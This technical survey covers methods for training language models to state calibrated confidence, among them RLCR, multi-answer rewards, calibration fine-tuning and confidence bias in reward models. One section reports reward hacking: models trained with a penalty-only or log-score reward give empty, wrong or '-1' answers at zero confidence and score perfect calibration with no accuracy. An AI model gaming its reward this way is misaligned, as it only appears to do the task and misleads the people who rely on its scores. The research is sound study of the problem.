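Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. A model that states a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, an average of 0.27. Stating 0.6 earns 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in both cases. In general, if the chance of being correct is p, the expected RLCR reward is

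p² − (q − p)²,

which is largest at q = p. An honest model then earns p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is correct with probability p and reports confidence p gets an average reward of −p(1 − p), while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. When Damani and colleagues trained on the penalty alone, accuracy fell to zero, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

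The correctness term can't always prevent this if the log score replaces the Brier score, because the log score has no upper limit. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer, which earns 0, therefore beats an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success. Multiplying the correctness term by 5 would lower the threshold to about 2%, but no finite multiplier removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists when the scoring rule is bounded.

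They tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence. Trained with the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. Trained with the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it 0% accuracy but a perfect calibration error of 0.00. On a more realistic question-answering task, the log version didn't collapse and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) later demonstrated this kind of reward hacking on practical datasets.

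### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

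| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error of the model trained only for correctness equals its error rate on both sets of tests, which means its stated confidence was close to certainty for almost every answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right. The claim in the paper's abstract that such training hurts calibration is true only on the other tests.

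RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. Its confidence also carries some information about which answers are right, since its AUROC was 0.69 and its Brier score was 0.21. A model that gave 62% confidence to every answer would also have had a calibration error near zero, but its Brier score would have been 0.235. On the other datasets, RLCR's calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

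The RLCR prompt asks the model to analyse its own uncertainty, which could account for part of the improvement, but the reward matters much more. Giving the same prompt to the model trained only for correctness lowered its HotpotQA calibration error from 0.37 to just 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

A separate run suggests that the kind of score also matters. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer. A model does best under this reward by answering whenever p is above one half, so the reward doesn't distinguish a p of 0.55 from one of 0.95. The zero-one score has the same weakness. The model from this run was as accurate as the one trained with RLCR, but its calibration error was 0.31. The comparison isn't exact, since this model wasn't trained to state its confidence. A closer test would train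 a model to state its confidence but use an improper score, such as the absolute error.

The gain also depends on the starting model. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 under RLCR and 0.36 under the correctness reward. One possible reason is that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values the model samples, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model nearly always outputs 95%, training provides little information about the reward for 60%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes reading the confidence from the network as a differentiable quantity, which would let training adjust it directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) still has the model state its confidence in words, but also uses statements of confidence made during the reasoning.

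### Several answers with a probability for each

Under RLCR, the best policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct, even if that answer has only a 40% chance. It correctly states 40% confidence, but a user who samples 50 replies will see the same answer 50 times. Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration from the frequencies of sampled answers, and by that measure the policy's confidence would be 100%.

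Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, address this by having the model list several answers in one reply. In one sample reply, a model considering a patient's symptoms gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list, minus the average squared error of their stated probabilities. If all the stated probabilities are honest, an answer with probability p contributes

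p − p(1 − p)/K

to the expected reward, where K is the length of the list. This increases with p, so the best list contains the K most likely answers. When only one answer can be right, a separate reward for correct formatting keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list three answers and compared it with an RLCR model that they sampled three times. On medical diagnosis, where several diagnoses can count as correct, the average number of correct answers among the three rose from 0.65 to 0.77, and the number of tokens fell from 1,378 to 510. All of the listed answers were distinct, compared with half of the RLCR samples. But the first answer was correct only 43% of the time, down from 55% for the RLCR model. The reward is no higher when the best answer comes first, which may explain part of this drop. On programming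 problems, the first answer's accuracy rose from 27% to 48%.

The model states the distribution in the text of its reply. It can write the same list every time it is asked, so its distribution over whole replies can be concentrated on one text even if the probabilities in that text are right.

### Rewards that subtract the policy's own probability

Another approach scores the policy's probabilities themselves. It suits *typed decision models*, which take a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward from an open-source version of such a model. The training procedure samples option a with probability p(a) and gives it the reward

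c(a) − p(a),

where c(a) is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. A standard policy-gradient update multiplies this reward by the gradient of log p(a). Averaged over the sampled options, the update is

Σ p(a) · (c(a) − p(a)) · ∇log p(a) = Σ (c(a) − p(a)) · ∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (c(a) − p(a))².

The last sum is the Brier score for several options, so on average training follows half of its downward gradient.

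Suppose A is correct on 60% of a group of similar questions, B is correct on the rest, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8. When the procedure samples A, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. For B it is 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. Training therefore moves probability from A to B until A's probability is 0.6, where both average rewards are zero. With a plain reward for correctness, the average would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B at any probability, so training would keep raising A's probability until it reached 1.

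When the correct option is known, a developer can instead minimise the Brier score directly, which avoids the noise from sampling. The reward is useful when the developer knows only whether the sampled option was right.

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested both approaches on a decision model that passes its input through the same layers up to eight times. Training directly on the sum of the log and Brier scores gave 72.0% accuracy on about 10,000 test questions, and a reward of this kind gave 71.7%. Dropping the Brier score from the sum raised the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.104. The log score alone is also strictly proper, so both losses have the same population minimiser, and the difference in calibration must come from limited data and training.

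Training with proper scores didn't remove overconfidence. On questions with a single right option, the model reported at least 90% confidence in about a fifth of its wrong answers. Its calibration error was 0.149 on harder or reworded versions of the tasks it had trained on.

This reward is hard to apply to open-ended text. A long answer may have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so subtracting it from c changes almost nothing, and the reward is effectively an ordinary reward for correctness. Subtracting the total probability of all answers with the same meaning would avoid the problem, but estimating that total would take many samples for each question.

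### Fine-tuning after DPO

Xiao and colleagues correct models' overconfidence after preference tuning is complete, and attribute it to preference collapse. Their main remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the loss −log π(correct letter), which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the log score. They found that adding a separate term for calibration error made little difference.

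The table gives calibration errors before and after this fine-tuning, on new questions from the same three tests and on the ARC-Challenge science questions.

| Model | Same tests, before | Same tests, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |
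| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 |

Accuracy rose by one to four points on the same tests. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning did much better than temperature scaling for OLMo 2 and Mistral, perhaps because it can correct each kind of question separately. But fine-tuning also trains the model on new questions and answers, so the improvement doesn't come only from the change of loss.

The paper divides models into two regimes to explain when such repairs should work. The threshold between them is the accuracy of the most accurate model with zero calibration error. Models below this threshold are "calibratable", meaning they can reach zero calibration error without losing accuracy. More accurate models are "non-calibratable" and must have some calibration error. This second claim follows directly from the definition of the threshold, and the paper leaves finding the threshold for a real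 network as an open problem.

Calibration alone imposes no such limit on accuracy, so the boundary must also reflect what a network can learn. A model at any level of accuracy can have zero calibration error on its chosen answers if it always gives them a probability equal to its overall accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues place their second method in the non-calibratable regime. It trains on the text of the questions as well as the answers, and adds a term that pulls the model's confidence towards its accuracy within each confidence bin. Llama's accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 64.1% for the first method, but its calibration error was 0.090. Without the added term, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor, even though the remaining loss, the log score, is proper. With the added term alone, the model guessed at random and was right 25% of the time, with almost no calibration error.

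The fine-tuned versions won between 46% and 62% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the original models, which is no sign of a general loss in chat quality. The study didn't measure whether the models' confidence in open-ended answers improved.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested reward models for a bias towards confident replies by adding a random confidence score to the answers in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, a reward model consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a score of 7 to 10 than to the one with 0 to 3. A DPO-tuned model, used as a reward model, did the same. Both gave the more confident copy a higher reward even when people had rejected the answer.

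The first remedy, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model R on four versions of each pair:

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence for chosen answers and low confidence for rejected ones. CDPO, the version for DPO, adds the same two terms to DPO's loss, with β log(π/π₀) as the reward. The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement from an answer, computes the reward r, compares it with a running average r̄, and trains on

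r + 2(r − r̄)(s − ½),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of these remedies requires knowing the correct answers, but none is a strictly proper score for confidence. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, like the absolute-error score, so the model does best by stating full confidence if it expects an answer to score above average and zero confidence otherwise. In PPO-M, the reward model can learn how often an answer is chosen, but a policy that maximises its reward still states high confidence whenever that frequency is above one half.

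Both remedies nevertheless reduced calibration error. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered directly, the error fell on all six tests. On CommonsenseQA it was 0.173 under ordinary PPO, 0.121 under PPO-M and 0.046 under PPO-C. AUROC rose on some tests and fell on others, staying between 0.49 and 0.61 for both remedies. The models seem to have become less confident overall without getting much better at recognising their mistakes. The paper also reports that CDPO reduced calibration error compared with DPO without lowering accuracy.

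These results suggest that the lack of a proper score may not be the only reason models are overconfident. Training that removes a bias towards confident wording can reduce overconfidence even if the new training objective isn't strictly proper.

### What carries over to preference data

*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the scale of rewards, which it distinguishes from matching confidence to the chance of being correct. Its targets put the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers 1 apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a 73% preference for the chosen answer, whether the annotators were unanimous or almost evenly split. A model could match these targets exactly and still assign full confidence to false statements.

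RLCR and calibration-aware fine-tuning both require labels showing which answers are correct. A preference label records only that one answer was preferred to another, and both answers may be wrong. Developers can apply a proper score to the forecast of which answer will be preferred, but DPO and IPO already do this.

A calibrated judge could partly replace an answer key. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested their company's judge model, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled responses and used its estimates as the reward when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Qwen3 model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key.

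On problems that the starting model usually failed, the judge's estimates averaged 0.28, although only 17% of the solutions were correct. The experiment didn't ask the trained model to state its own confidence. If a developer used the judge's estimates in place of c in the RLCR reward, the model would learn to match them, including their overconfidence on hard problems. A judge can also be calibrated only against some definition of a correct answer, and people may not agree on one for open-ended requests, such as advice or a poem.

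Even with reliable labels, scoring stated confidence wouldn't determine how a preference-tuned policy divides its probability among whole answers. In the example with four answers, DPO's two optimal policies could both state the right confidence for every answer they give and still differ greatly in how often they write the uncompared answers. Damani and colleagues also tried applying the Brier penalty only to the part of the reply that discusses and states confidence. When they started from a model trained for correctness, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. The same approach could teach a preference-tuned model to report its confidence more honestly, but it wouldn't directly train the model's answers.
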